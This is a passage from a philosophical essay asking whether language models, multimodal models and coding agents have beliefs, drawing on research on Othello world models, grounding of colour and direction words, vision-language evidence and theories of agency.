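A person who knows Othello can apply one rule, that trapped discs change colour, anywhere on the board. Millière and Buckner describe the network as instead having a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate and sometimes conflicting rules that together usually give the right position.

For example, one unit activates when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the network towards treating the discs on B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. This is often correct, because the new disc on A4 may trap those on B4 and C4 against one on D4. The unit also activates in some positions where this is wrong, and later layers usually correct the mistake. It has no effect on the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

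Nanda and colleagues had already found that, from about the middle of a game, the network often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete position. When the board is nearly full, most empty squares may be legal moves, so it may be possible to find legal moves without first working out the complete position. But changing the position represented in the activations still changed the network's moves late in the game, so it was also using the position.

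A model can pass a test of whether its next move is legal even if it has a poor grasp of the position. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions, because a column is rarely full.

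Vafa and colleagues therefore looked further ahead. Two sequences of moves that lead to the same position should allow exactly the same continuations, and sequences that lead to different positions should eventually allow different ones. They applied these tests to networks trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks nearly always chose a valid next turn and usually found the shortest route. But the street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the networks' routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The networks also performed poorly when given detours. Vafa and colleagues report similar gaps between performance and coherence in Othello and logic puzzles.

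*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) looks at how a trained model generalises from a few examples of a new task, because this reveals what the model treats as alike. In Othello, models tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next. Such a model might treat two positions that allowed the same moves as the same, even if the discs were in different places.

Other recent evidence is more favourable. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. They reported up to 99 per cent accuracy and found that the models learned very similar features. This doesn't answer the objection about coherence, since the models could all use similar patchworks of rules.

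The two sets of findings are compatible. The Othello network has states that carry information about individual squares, and its moves depend on them, but it doesn't work out the position by one general method. People can also have true beliefs without a coherent picture of the whole. A woman may know twenty routes through her city and still draw a bad map of it, but we would still say she has beliefs about where the station is. Unlike a text-only network, though, she can look around when a road is closed. The network has to rely on what it already represents and the text it is given.

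Networks sometimes find a general method. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 is 2 on a twelve-hour clock. It first memorised the training examples, and later learned to represent the numbers as points on a circle and add them by moving around it.

Suppose a cat moves between three rooms with fixed probabilities, and someone outside hears only the noises it makes. An ideal listener would keep a probability for each room and update all three after every noise. In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained networks to predict the next symbol generated by hidden processes of this general kind, and found that the networks' activations were arranged like the probabilities an ideal listener would have. The activations also distinguished cases where the predictions for the next symbol were the same but those for later symbols differed.

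Such a state is a much better candidate for a degree of belief than the probability of a token, because it concerns where the cat is rather than which word comes next. However, the experiments used artificial processes whose rules the researchers knew in full, and nobody can write down the rules of the process that produced the text on the internet.

### Places, colours and directions

Some studies have looked for maps in models trained on ordinary text. In 2024 work that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama-2 models the names of places and events, and trained linear probes to read their locations and dates from the activations. The probes' results matched the real locations and dates well, and changing the prompt made little difference. Some individual units reliably tracked place or time. The models had never seen a map, though they had presumably read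 many sentences about which places are near each other.

A probe trained to predict cities' locations from a model's activations could place Lyon roughly correctly even if the activations only registered that Lyon is in France, because it could learn where France is from other French cities. A harder test would be to train the probe without any French cities and then test it on Lyon and Paris. Even if it placed them correctly, that would only show that the activations contained the information. The model might still use a remembered sentence to answer a question about which city is further north.

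In 2025 work cited by Goldstein and Levinstein, Lindsey and colleagues traced how a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, combines facts to reach an answer. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When they replaced those features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model was using a fact about where Dallas is. It is weaker evidence about what models learn from text alone, because this model may also have learned from images. Millière and Buckner still consider it controversial whether full-size language models use an inner structure that matches the world's, as the Othello network does with its board.

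In 2021, Abdou and colleagues compared text-only models' representations of colour words with human judgements of how similar the colours look, and found that the two partly matched. Models learn, for instance, that some colour words belong closer together than others. But as the permutation problem showed, matching relations don't determine which word goes with which colour.

A few examples might be enough for a text-only model to connect direction words to positions in a grid. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested this in 2022 with GPT-3. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, GPT-3 received grids of 0s containing a single 1, along with sample answers giving the direction of the 1. Given examples of only northerly and easterly positions, it could describe southerly and westerly ones. It could also handle grids of new sizes and rotated grids, where the direction words no longer had their usual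 meanings.

The four compass words form a ring, just as the four colour words did. A learner who knows only how these words relate to one another has eight ways to lay them over a grid. One example of north reduces these to two, because east could still be on either side, and an example of east leaves one. So a learner who already has the right structure needs very few examples.

Patel and Pavlick did the same with colours, giving GPT-3 three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue light in each. GPT-3 could name blues after seeing examples of reds. Web pages often list colour names next to these numbers, so it might have memorised the pairs. They therefore also rotated the colours, which changed the usual pairs but preserved the relations between colours.

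It is debatable how much grounding this provides, because GPT-3 still received only text. This hardly matters for directions, since the grid was in the prompt and GPT-3 was describing an arrangement it had been given. It matters more for colours, because GPT-3 connected "blue" with three numbers, and it takes a person or a screen to connect those numbers with anything blue.

Later work suggests that models' categories partly resemble ours. Xie and Alanwar cite evidence that language models, like human languages, divide colours in a way that comes close to the best balance between using few words and communicating accurately. They also report that models' representations capture the boundaries between human categories but lose finer distinctions that people make within them.

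### Sensory and bodily features

Qihui Xu and colleagues published a much broader comparison in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They had language models rate about 4,400 words that people had already rated in two large surveys. Some ratings had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant or emotionally exciting a thing is. Others measured how much people experience the thing through sight, touch, hearing, taste or smell, or through actions with a part of the body, such as the hand or foot.

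The models agreed with people most on features that were neither sensory nor motor, less on sensory features, and least on motor ones. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on features related to vision. Those models may also have differed from the others in size and training, but a general improvement alone would not explain why the benefit appeared in visual features.

This is roughly what we would expect if people leave out what everyone with a body already knows. They often write that a funeral was sad, but seldom mention which muscles they used to climb the steps. A model can therefore have plenty of evidence for rating emotion and little for rating movement. The study measures only the ratings models write when asked, though, so it doesn't show how their inner states differ from ours.

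Another large comparison found closer agreement. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes how Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million judgements about which object in a group was the odd one out, using 1,854 objects. People made some of the judgements, while ChatGPT-3.5 and a Google model that also takes in images made others. Du and colleagues found that 66 features could account for each set of judgements, including whether something is an animal or has a fine pattern. The models' features matched people's well.

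The tasks probably explain much of the difference from Xu's results. Text conveys very well what kinds of thing a cat, a dog and a lorry are, and someone who knows this can pick the odd one out even if she has never stroked a cat.

### What blind people know about colour

People born blind, like a text-only model, learn about colour from what others say. In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 adults blind from birth and a group of sighted adults to order animals by size and height, and to sort them by shape, texture and colour. The two groups differed most in their knowledge of the animals' colours.

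That is surprising if blind people learn about appearance by remembering descriptions, because sighted people find colour the easiest of these features to put into words. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people often infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that bats are small flying mammals may infer that they are textured like mice and shaped like birds. Colour is harder to infer this way, and someone who knows that polar bears are bears might even think they are brown.

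In a second study, published in 2021, Kim, Bedny and colleagues asked about reasons as well as facts. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars, and explained this in similar ways. They also applied this reasoning to imaginary objects. The blind participants understood that an animal's or fruit's colour tends to depend on its kind, that a sign's colour helps people recognise it, and that a car's colour is usually a matter of taste.

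Blind people can therefore use their beliefs about colour to make inferences about new cases. This strengthens the earlier point that people can have beliefs about a property they have never experienced.

A blind woman is not comparable to something with no experience at all, because she can draw on her other senses. When somebody tells her that colour helps people tell objects apart at a distance, she can compare this with telling them apart by sound. She also has wants and a human brain. A text-only model can make sense of colour words only through other words.

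Models also seem to be good at what blind people find hard. A competent model will almost always say that bananas are yellow, because its training text says so many times. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that a person takes in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20, which is three to five orders of magnitude fewer than a large language model is trained on. A model's correct answer about bananas may therefore reflect only how much it has read. Its answers about why two cars can differ in colour are more informative, particularly if the model can apply the same reasoning to an object that nobody has described before.

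### Do text and image models converge?

A language model and an image model can learn from entirely different data and still represent things in similar ways. For example, both may represent cats as more similar to dogs than to lorries. The best-known version of this idea is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that different AI systems are converging on a single representation of the reality behind their data.

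If a language model's arrangement of words is similar enough to an image model's arrangement of pictures, somebody could match the words to the pictures without any labels. Suppose, with invented figures, that a language model gives "cat" and "dog" a similarity of 0.8, "dog" and "lorry" 0.2, and "cat" and "lorry" 0.1. An image model sorts unlabelled pictures into groups A, B and C, and gives A and B a similarity of 0.7, A and C 0.2, and B and C 0.1. A and B are the most similar pair, so they must be the two animals, and C is the lorry. A is more similar to C than B is, so A is the dog and B is the cat.

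Ramidi and Scharp report that Schnaus and colleagues have done this with real models. With ten categories, there are 3,628,800 ways to match the words to the groups. In a small experiment, checking them all and choosing the best fit gave up to 100 per cent correct matches. A more practical method labelled individual pictures on a standard test correctly 51.1 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

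Knowing a few word-image pairs helps a learner a lot in matching new words to new images. Aho and colleagues gave a simulated learner some words already linked to images, then had it choose between the two possible ways to pair two new words with two new images. It was right roughly 80 per cent of the time with about 21 known pairs, and about 90 per cent of the time with 83. Xie and Alanwar add that as vision and language models get larger, the distances between things in their representations become more similar.

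Other results are much weaker. He and colleagues compared how two language models arranged words with the brain responses of people listening to stories, and found correlations of only about 0.06 and 0.09. Because brain recordings are noisy, such low correlations don't prove that the arrangements differ, but they are poor evidence that the arrangements are the same. Xu's findings also count against full convergence, since text-only models differed most from people on bodily features.

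Ramidi and Scharp accept that models share a structure that standard data preparation does not explain away, but they reject the conclusion that models have discovered a fundamental level of reality. The similarity could come from training methods, from how human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth. The last two seem especially hard to rule out. People took most of the photographs and wrote most of the text, and they tend to photograph and write about the same things. A model trained on holiday pictures and another trained on travel blogs could both associate beaches with palm trees, although most beaches have none.

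Agreement between models also doesn't show that either has beliefs. An arrangement that puts "cat" near "dog" isn't a belief, because it doesn't represent any cat or dog as being somewhere or having done something. To have beliefs, a model would need states more like the ones in the Othello network that represent a particular square as taken.

Convergence is relevant to whether text contains enough structure to connect words with things, and the matching experiments suggest that it often does. But matching, like translation between languages, requires two patterns to compare, and a text-only model has only the one it learned from text.

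## What changes when a model is given images and sound

A multimodal model has pictures, and often sound, to match with the words it has read.

### How a picture enters the model

A language model can take in a picture only as a series of vectors, or lists of numbers. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), a program resizes and crops each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, then cuts it into 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 in all, each 14 pixels square. Each patch starts out as 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, for the red, green and blue in each pixel.

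A separate network, the vision encoder, turns the patches into 256 vectors. It mixes in information from neighbouring patches, so the vector for a bit of white china can reflect that the china belongs to a cup. A small component called a projector then converts each vector to the length the language model uses for words. As *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes, the system puts the picture's vectors before those for the user's words, and the language model processes them all as one sequence. If the user asks about a cup, the model's attention mechanism can use the vectors for the patches that show it. Sound can enter in much the same way, with short slices of a recording in place of patches.

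At first the language model can't use the converted vectors, so developers train the system on captioned pictures and on web pages that mix pictures with text. If the caption is "an empty cup on a windowsill", the model learns to predict "empty" as it would in training on text, but it can now use the picture too. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which only the words count towards the loss. The model never has to predict any part of the picture, so training rewards it for using the picture only where that helps it predict the words.

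### Vision added late or from the start

Many developers add vision to a language model that has already learned from text. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which training adjusts the projector and leaves the language model's weights fixed. Through this training, pictures of cups come to activate the states for "cup" that the model had already formed from text.

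Other developers train on text and pictures together from the first step, so the same weights adapt to both. According to *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), the field is moving this way, and an early start encourages stronger visual learning. The division isn't sharp, though. The model in *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) is trained from scratch on vision and language, but it receives its pictures through a vision encoder whose weights stay fixed. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models from scratch and found that designs with a separate vision encoder had no inherent advantage over designs without one.

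It is unclear whether adding vision late works better than starting with it. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) found that, with the amount of data fixed, adding vision late made models better at predicting captions but worse at predicting ordinary text. The advantage with captions shrank as models grew, and a model four times as large would have about half of it. Their largest model had only 3.5 billion weights, so this may not hold for the leading systems.

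Liew and colleagues also estimated how well training on plain text prepares a model for captions. One token of text helped about as much as 0.013 tokens of captioned pictures, a ratio of about 77 to one. This suggests that text supplies very little of what a model needs to describe a picture. But web captions are also short and oddly written, and ordinary prose wouldn't prepare a model for that either.

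### Asking whether a cup is full

Suppose a user photographs a cup of tea from above and asks whether it is full. The camera turns light from the tea into pixels, the model converts patches of those pixels into vectors, and it writes that the cup is about half full. A text-only model could have said this only if the user had described the level of the tea, but the multimodal model can report it from the photo without anyone having put it into words.

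If the model writes that the cup is full when the photograph shows otherwise, the evidence against its statement is already in its input, so the user can ask it to look again without telling it the answer. She can also drink some tea and send another photograph. A text-only model can discover a mistake about her cup only from what somebody writes.

One correct answer doesn't show that the model used the picture. People mostly photograph cups with something in them, so a model could do quite well by guessing. The user could test this by sending a photograph of the same cup empty and checking whether the answer changes. She could also photograph an opaque mug from the side, where the correct answer is that the picture doesn't show what's inside. If she forgets to attach a photograph, the correct answer is that there is no photograph to look at.

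### How words become linked to scenes

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism that connects a word with what it describes. They trained small models from scratch on transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes on what was going on, such as a child taking a book from its mother. They gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so nothing in the tokens themselves linked "book" in a note to "book" in speech.

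They then tested 100 common nouns. In one example, a note said that a child had asked for a new book, and the child's speech began "I love this". They measured the surprisal of the spoken "book" as the next word and compared it with its surprisal when the note mentioned a toy instead. As training went on, surprisal kept falling when the note matched but soon levelled off when it didn't. Early in training, a matching note helped most with words whose note and speech tokens often appeared close together. This correlation later weakened while the benefit kept growing, so the models had learned more than which tokens tend to occur together.

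A model's attention mechanism consists of many units called heads. Wu and colleagues identified the heads that carried information from the object in the note to the point where the model predicts the spoken word, and switched them off. Late in training, this raised the word's surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, which roughly halves its typical probability. Switching off the same number of other heads, chosen at random, left surprisal almost unchanged, at 4.76.

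The "scenes" in this experiment were written tokens, so it shows how a model links symbols with other symbols. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated it with photographs and dialogues about them, using a vision encoder trained without any text. For the mismatched cases, they used an image generator to paint over the relevant object. The benefit of a match was smaller but still clear. Switching off the attention heads that drew mainly on the image patches showing the object raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11.

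This is good causal evidence that a small model's choice of word can depend on the part of a picture that shows what the word names. Wu and colleagues also found heads with the same pattern in a full-scale model, LLaVA-1.5, but they have not yet systematically tested how the model behaves without these heads.

### Going by the picture or by expectation

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about pictures without supplying them. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing pictures more than 60 per cent of the time. On six standard tests of visual understanding, four leading models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy without the pictures. A small text-only model, trained on questions about chest X-rays with the X-rays removed, outscored radiologists on new questions of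 the same kind.

These results show a flaw in the tests, since the wording of the questions often gives the answer away. Models may still use pictures when they have them. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used questions designed to reveal as little as possible, and the scores of open-weight models (those anyone can download) fell to between 1 and 9 per cent without the pictures.

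Pictures that conflict with what a model expects are more informative. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) used 4,500 pictures of unusual but possible things, such as a boy's written answer of 110 to a sum that comes to 114. Each model answered a multiple-choice question without the picture, then again with it. When its first answer was wrong, GPT-5.5 repeated it after seeing the picture 26 per cent of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 29 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 30 per cent. With the picture, the three models gave the right answer 66 to 70 per cent of the time. In all six families of open-weight models tested, the largest model repeated its first answer less often than the smallest. This suggests that larger models do better in this respect, although Ma and colleagues conclude that they do not.

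Results from July 2026 look worse. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 correctly answered 78.3 per cent of questions about ordinary pictures but only 46.7 per cent of questions about pictures altered to break an expectation, such as how many wings a bird has. However, the test was deliberately hard, because the prompts reminded the models of what is usual before asking what was there. GPT-5 is also an older model than GPT-5.5.

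The wording of a question can also make a model less likely to report what a picture shows. Xie and Alanwar showed six open-weight models photographs with recoloured objects, such as a purple banana. The models named the colour they were shown in 64 to 79 per cent of cases, but asking about a "banana" rather than an "object" lowered the probability of that answer by 4 to 9 percentage points.

Such mistakes could mean that a model can't detect the unusual feature, or that it can but answers with what is usual. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, distinguished between these explanations using pictures such as a three-legged peacock, for which models often answer that there are two legs. They put 16 examples in the prompt, such as a picture of a five-legged dog with the correct answer. The largest model's accuracy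 rose by 27.2 percentage points on pictures that broke an expectation, but by only 2.9 on ordinary ones. Its weights had not changed, so it must often have been able to get the answer from the picture already. However, its accuracy at counting the legs of ordinary animals fell by 6.3 points, so the examples didn't simply improve its perception.

A model that sides with text against a picture may even be treating the evidence sensibly. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four small open-weight models a passage and a picture that supported different answers. They blurred the picture by varying amounts, and replaced words in the passage at random. The models shifted gradually towards the clearer source, and a simple sum predicted their preferences fairly well:

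*preference for the text's answer = text weight × text evidence + picture weight × picture evidence + initial preference*

The evidence and the preferences are log-odds, so 0 means the two answers are equally likely, and negative numbers favour the picture's answer. Suppose a note says the cup is full and a photograph shows it half empty. In this example, with invented figures, the note's evidence is 2.0 and the photograph's is −1.5, the weights are 0.8 for text and 1.0 for pictures, and there is no initial preference. The total is 0.8 × 2.0 − 1.0 × 1.5 = 0.1, which gives the note's answer a probability of about 52 per cent. The model favours the note even though it gives pictures more weight, because the note is stronger evidence. Barua and colleagues think this largely explains the "blind faith in text" that earlier researchers had reported.

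Models seem to handle sound less well. Xie and Alanwar describe a test in which the words conflict with the voice, as when a young adult's voice says that the speaker is elderly. Twelve models judged correctly from the voice only 6 to 31 per cent of the time and gave the answer suggested by the words 64 per cent of the time. This is partly because their audio encoders learned to transcribe speech, which doesn't require tracking how a voice sounds.

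### Supplied pictures and an animal's perception

Even a model that always relied on the picture would differ from the dog, because a dog chooses where to look. If it wants to know whether an opaque mug is empty, it can put its nose over the rim. A model given a photograph of the mug from the side has only the angle the user chose. Many systems can now crop or zoom in on a picture, but neither will show what is inside the mug.

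Sun and colleagues tested whether close-ups help models when the picture conflicts with expectation. With the type of close-up that helped each model most, Claude Sonnet 4 gained 11.8 percentage points and GPT-5 gained 4.5, while most of the open-weight models gained nothing. But the experimenters knew where the answer was and made the close-ups themselves, so the models didn't have to decide where to look. Live video brings a model somewhat closer to the dog. By 2025, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini could both take video from a phone's camera, so an assistant could ask the user to hold the phone above the mug, though it still needed the user to agree to move it.

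Live video also makes the input more continuous, although the model typically receives a series of still frames. But the dog's senses keep working when nobody has asked it anything, which is how it notices the cat, whereas the assistant's video ends when the user closes the app. This difference matters more than the amount of data. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that the human eye sends the brain roughly 10 million bits a second. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, at 8 bits per colour, contains about 1.2 million bits, so eight or nine such pictures a second would supply as much raw data, though much of it would be repetitive.

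Animals also keep learning from what they perceive, as the jays did with rotten worms. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so examples like the five-legged dog affect its answers only while they are in the prompt. But products with memory can save a note that the user's blue mug has a thick base and looks fuller than it is, and add that note to later prompts. Ma and Narayanan would count this as learning from experience, because their definition includes changes a system makes to things outside itself, such as files. A note may well be enough for a lasting belief about one mug, but it won't make the model better at judging mugs in general, as practice would.

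### Whether the grounding criterion is now met

If any causal link is enough, a multimodal model meets the grounding criterion whenever a picture of something helps to produce its answer. A text-only model already met this version through other people's descriptions, but a picture can connect a model to a cup that nobody has described. The link has to exist in each case, so when a model describes a cup in a photograph that the user forgot to attach, its description is not about any cup. In the three-legged peacock example, the peacock in the picture did cause the model to write about a peacock. The model's state is therefore about that bird but wrong about its legs, much as the dog's state was about the cat but wrong about the tree.

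A stricter version requires a believer to perceive its own surroundings. A model that receives photographs fails this requirement, since a picture taken last year in another country doesn't show where the model is, if it has a location at all. Live video is a less clear case. A woman who watches her cat through a webcam from her office sees the cat and can form beliefs about what it is doing now, so a camera can extend perception to a distant place. But she also has surroundings of her own, while the model has only the video. It would be misleading to call a kitchen the model's own surroundings merely because a user points her phone at it, so even a model with live video probably fails the requirement.

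The version that requires a history of selection gives different answers for different subjects. Some cups in captioned pictures are full and others are empty, so a state that tracks the cup in the picture helps a model predict "full" or "empty", and training favours the state because it tracks the cup. But nearly all peacocks have two legs, so a state that tracks the legs in the picture predicts little better than one that tracks how many legs peacocks usually have, and training does little to favour the first. Ma and colleagues found that models followed the picture most readily on physical properties and least readily on science and mathematics, where expectations are seldom wrong. This pattern fits the explanation, although they did not test it.

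The case is also stronger for models trained on pictures from the start. If developers add vision late and keep the language model's weights fixed, training on pictures changes only the projector, and the language model's states for "full" and "empty" still get their functions from text. In a model whose weights are trained on words and pictures together, these states can have the function of tracking what a picture shows. Such a model could meet this version of the criterion for whether a cup is full but fail it for how many legs a peacock has.

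## What changes when a model can act

A model that has only a photograph of an opaque mug cannot look over the rim to see what is inside. An agentic model can sometimes do something equivalent, because it chooses a step, sees the result and then chooses another.

### The loop and a missing file

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define agents as things that perform actions, observe the effects and use this feedback to adapt what they do. An agentic language model, in their account, is a language model plus a harness, the program that calls the model again and again. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools. When the model writes a request for a tool in the right format, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt. The model then revises its plan and writes the next request, until it reports that it has finished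 or reaches a limit. Since a prompt can only hold so much, many agents also write notes to a file and read them back later.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make her program wait 30 seconds for a slow website instead of 10. The program's manual mentions a file called settings.json, so the agent tries to open it and gets an error because the file doesn't exist. The agent then searches the folder for the word "timeout", finds it in a file called config.yaml, changes 10 to 30, and runs the program to check that it waits. It also writes a note that the settings are in config.yaml and that the manual is out of date.

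Trying to open settings.json makes sense only if the agent assumed the file existed, much as barking up the oak makes sense only if the dog assumed the cat was there. The agent also discovered its mistake by acting, whereas the text-only chatbot had to wait for someone to mention the maple.

A sceptic can say that the model has simply learned to continue a pattern, because programmers often search a folder after a failed command. As with the jays, we can test this by changing the agent's goal. Suppose settings.json used to contain a password and the user wants the file gone. The same error message is now evidence that the job is done, so a good agent will look for stray copies and then stop. If the agent behaves suitably in both cases, it is using the same information for different goals, which meets the loose version of the action criterion. The strict version also requires the goal to be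 something the agent itself wants.

### Butlin's test for agency and his conditions for desire

The philosopher Fred Dretske described a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and because of this correlation, the state comes to cause pecking. Dretske was willing to say that the bird then believes that red pellets are in front of it, and that its pecking is an action.

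In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) objects that this account is too broad. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to output the label "panda" when its internal activity matched the pattern that goes with pictures of pandas. It meets Dretske's conditions but doesn't pursue any goal. Butlin thinks it lacks sensitivity to instrumental value, which means producing an output because of what that output makes possible later. AlexNet could not have learned this, because its labels had no effect on which picture it received next.

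Systems trained by reinforcement learning can learn it. Such a system receives numerical rewards, and its actions affect the situations it faces afterwards. One method, Q-learning, estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. After every action it adjusts the estimate according to an error:

*error = reward + discount × value of the best next action − current estimate*

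Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for a correct edit and nothing for searching a folder. All its estimates start at 0, the discount is 0.9, and each adjustment is half the error. The first correct edit has an error of 1, so its estimated value rises to 0.5. The next time the agent searches the folder and can then make that edit, the error for searching is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the estimated value of searching rises to 0.225. The agent now has a reason to search, even though searching itself has never earned a reward. Developers generally use other algorithms for language models, but these can also reward early steps for a later success.

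Pretraining is more like AlexNet's training in this respect. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, an unsigned set of lecture slides, summarises how Butlin applied his test to language models in 2024. He considered chatbots without further training a borderline case. Those trained on human ratings passed, with the reservation that they were trained on single replies, not whole conversations. Agents with memory and explicit goals passed more clearly, and agents built to evaluate and improve their own attempts passed beyond doubt. The reservation applies less now, because developers also train models on multi-step tasks and reward the final outcome, such as a program that passes its tests. A 2026 coding agent is therefore a stronger case than the ChatGPT that Butlin considered.

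But Butlin doesn't think having a goal amounts to having a desire. He uses Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off, though he doesn't want to hear anything and sees no point in doing it. According to the slides, Butlin thinks such cases lack two things that desire requires. The process that selects actions must be a kind of practical reasoning, which succeeds or fails depending on whether the actions serve the objective. Desires must also come from processes that tend to make them fit together, for example by leading someone to give up a want that keeps frustrating the others.

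Rewarding an agent for finishing tasks helps with practical reasoning, because the training favours outputs that reach the stated goal over outputs that merely resemble what a person with that goal would write. It does less for coherence, because if the user asks for a longer wait on Monday and a shorter one on Tuesday, the agent will normally carry out both requests without having to reconcile them.

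Quinn's example also shows why these conditions may not matter for belief. Even if the man doesn't really desire to turn on the radio, he plainly believes it is off, and this belief guides him to turn it on. In that case, a belief can guide action when paired with something less than a desire, and a coding agent's goal might be enough.

### Dung's five dimensions

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) describes agency as a capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, and allows that AI systems can have some degree of it. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) divides agency into five dimensions, so one system can rank above another on some and below it on others. The table compares a text-only chatbot, a 2026 coding agent and a scrub jay on these dimensions.

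| Dimension | Text-only chatbot | Coding agent | Scrub jay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness: pursuing an outcome despite obstacles | Limited to its replies | Strong within a task | Strong |
| Autonomy: starting to act by itself and relying on what it has learned | Low: it waits for a prompt | Mixed: it continues alone but seldom starts alone | High |
| Efficacy: affecting the world without somebody else's help | None, in Dung's view | High on a computer, little beyond it | High |
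| Planning: choosing steps for what they make possible later | Limited | Considerable | Some: Dung's own example |
| Intentionality: having beliefs and reflecting on them as reasons | In doubt | In doubt | In doubt |

Some of Dung's judgments were about systems that could do less than today's products. He wrote that ChatGPT starts acting only when prompted, and that language models cannot affect the world themselves unless something is added to them. Since 2025, ChatGPT has been able to run tasks on a schedule, though somebody still has to set the schedule. A coding agent changes files directly. Dung gives a video-game character low efficacy because its world is only virtual, but that reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that works on a bank's payment system.

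These gains in agency don't automatically make a system more of a believer. Dung says that people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, lack efficacy, yet they have beliefs like anyone else's. Intentionality can't serve as evidence of belief either, since it includes having beliefs.

Dung borrows a useful account of belief from Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak. On this account, a believer needs informational states that are separate from its motives and can combine with different motives. These states must have some internal structure, with elements that stand for things or properties, and must change in response to new evidence. The coding agent seems to qualify, because it can use the information that settings.json is missing for two different purposes and would revise its view if the file turned up in another folder. Dung suggests that for such beliefs to count as the agent's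 reasons, the agent must also be able to consider them as reasons and approve or reject them, which few animals could do.

### Who or what has the belief

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents have beliefs and desires on nearly every leading theory. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Its characters ran on GPT-3.5, and each had a written backstory with goals and a growing file of observations. The model rated the observations for importance, drew general conclusions from them and planned the character's day. One character, whose backstory included the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party, invited the others and asked what they would like to do there.

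A dispositionalist can point out that the character tended to do what would make the party a success if the character's information was correct. An interpretationist can add that little besides the party connects all those conversations. For a representationalist, the sentences in the file have content and help to cause behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini therefore conclude that the characters have a language of thought, which is English.

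Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that theories that make belief depend partly on conscious experience may count language agents only as borderline believers, and that theories that define belief by the details of human psychology may exclude them. They also add a condition to exclude puppets. A marionette might move exactly as a believer would, but explaining each movement requires citing the puppeteer's thoughts about it. Nobody decides each step of a language agent this way, except perhaps a user who dictates every command.

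The strongest objection is that it isn't clear what has the beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say the best candidate for an agent's belief is a sentence stored in its memory. But a stored sentence such as "The settings are in config.yaml" has no effect on what the agent does unless a program opens the file it is in.

In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of a person's mind. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to remember, including a museum's address. In their view, Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up, because he relies on his notebook as other people rely on memory. But Otto already wants to see an exhibition and understands what he reads. His notes might hold some of his beliefs, but his case doesn't show that notes could give beliefs to something that had none.

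The model is a better candidate for the part that understands the notes, since it reads them and chooses the next command. But the same model may be working for a thousand other users who keep their settings in different places. It would be odd to say that the model believes all of this at once, or that it believes only what is in one user's prompt.

Replacing one part at a time helps show where the belief is held. If the developers keep the notes and install another competent model, the agent will still open config.yaml. If they keep the model and erase the notes, it will probably go back to settings.json. This suggests that the belief about where this program keeps its settings belongs to the model, harness and notes together. The general knowledge that programs often keep their settings in ".yaml" files would survive the loss of the notes, so it is more natural to attribute it to the model.

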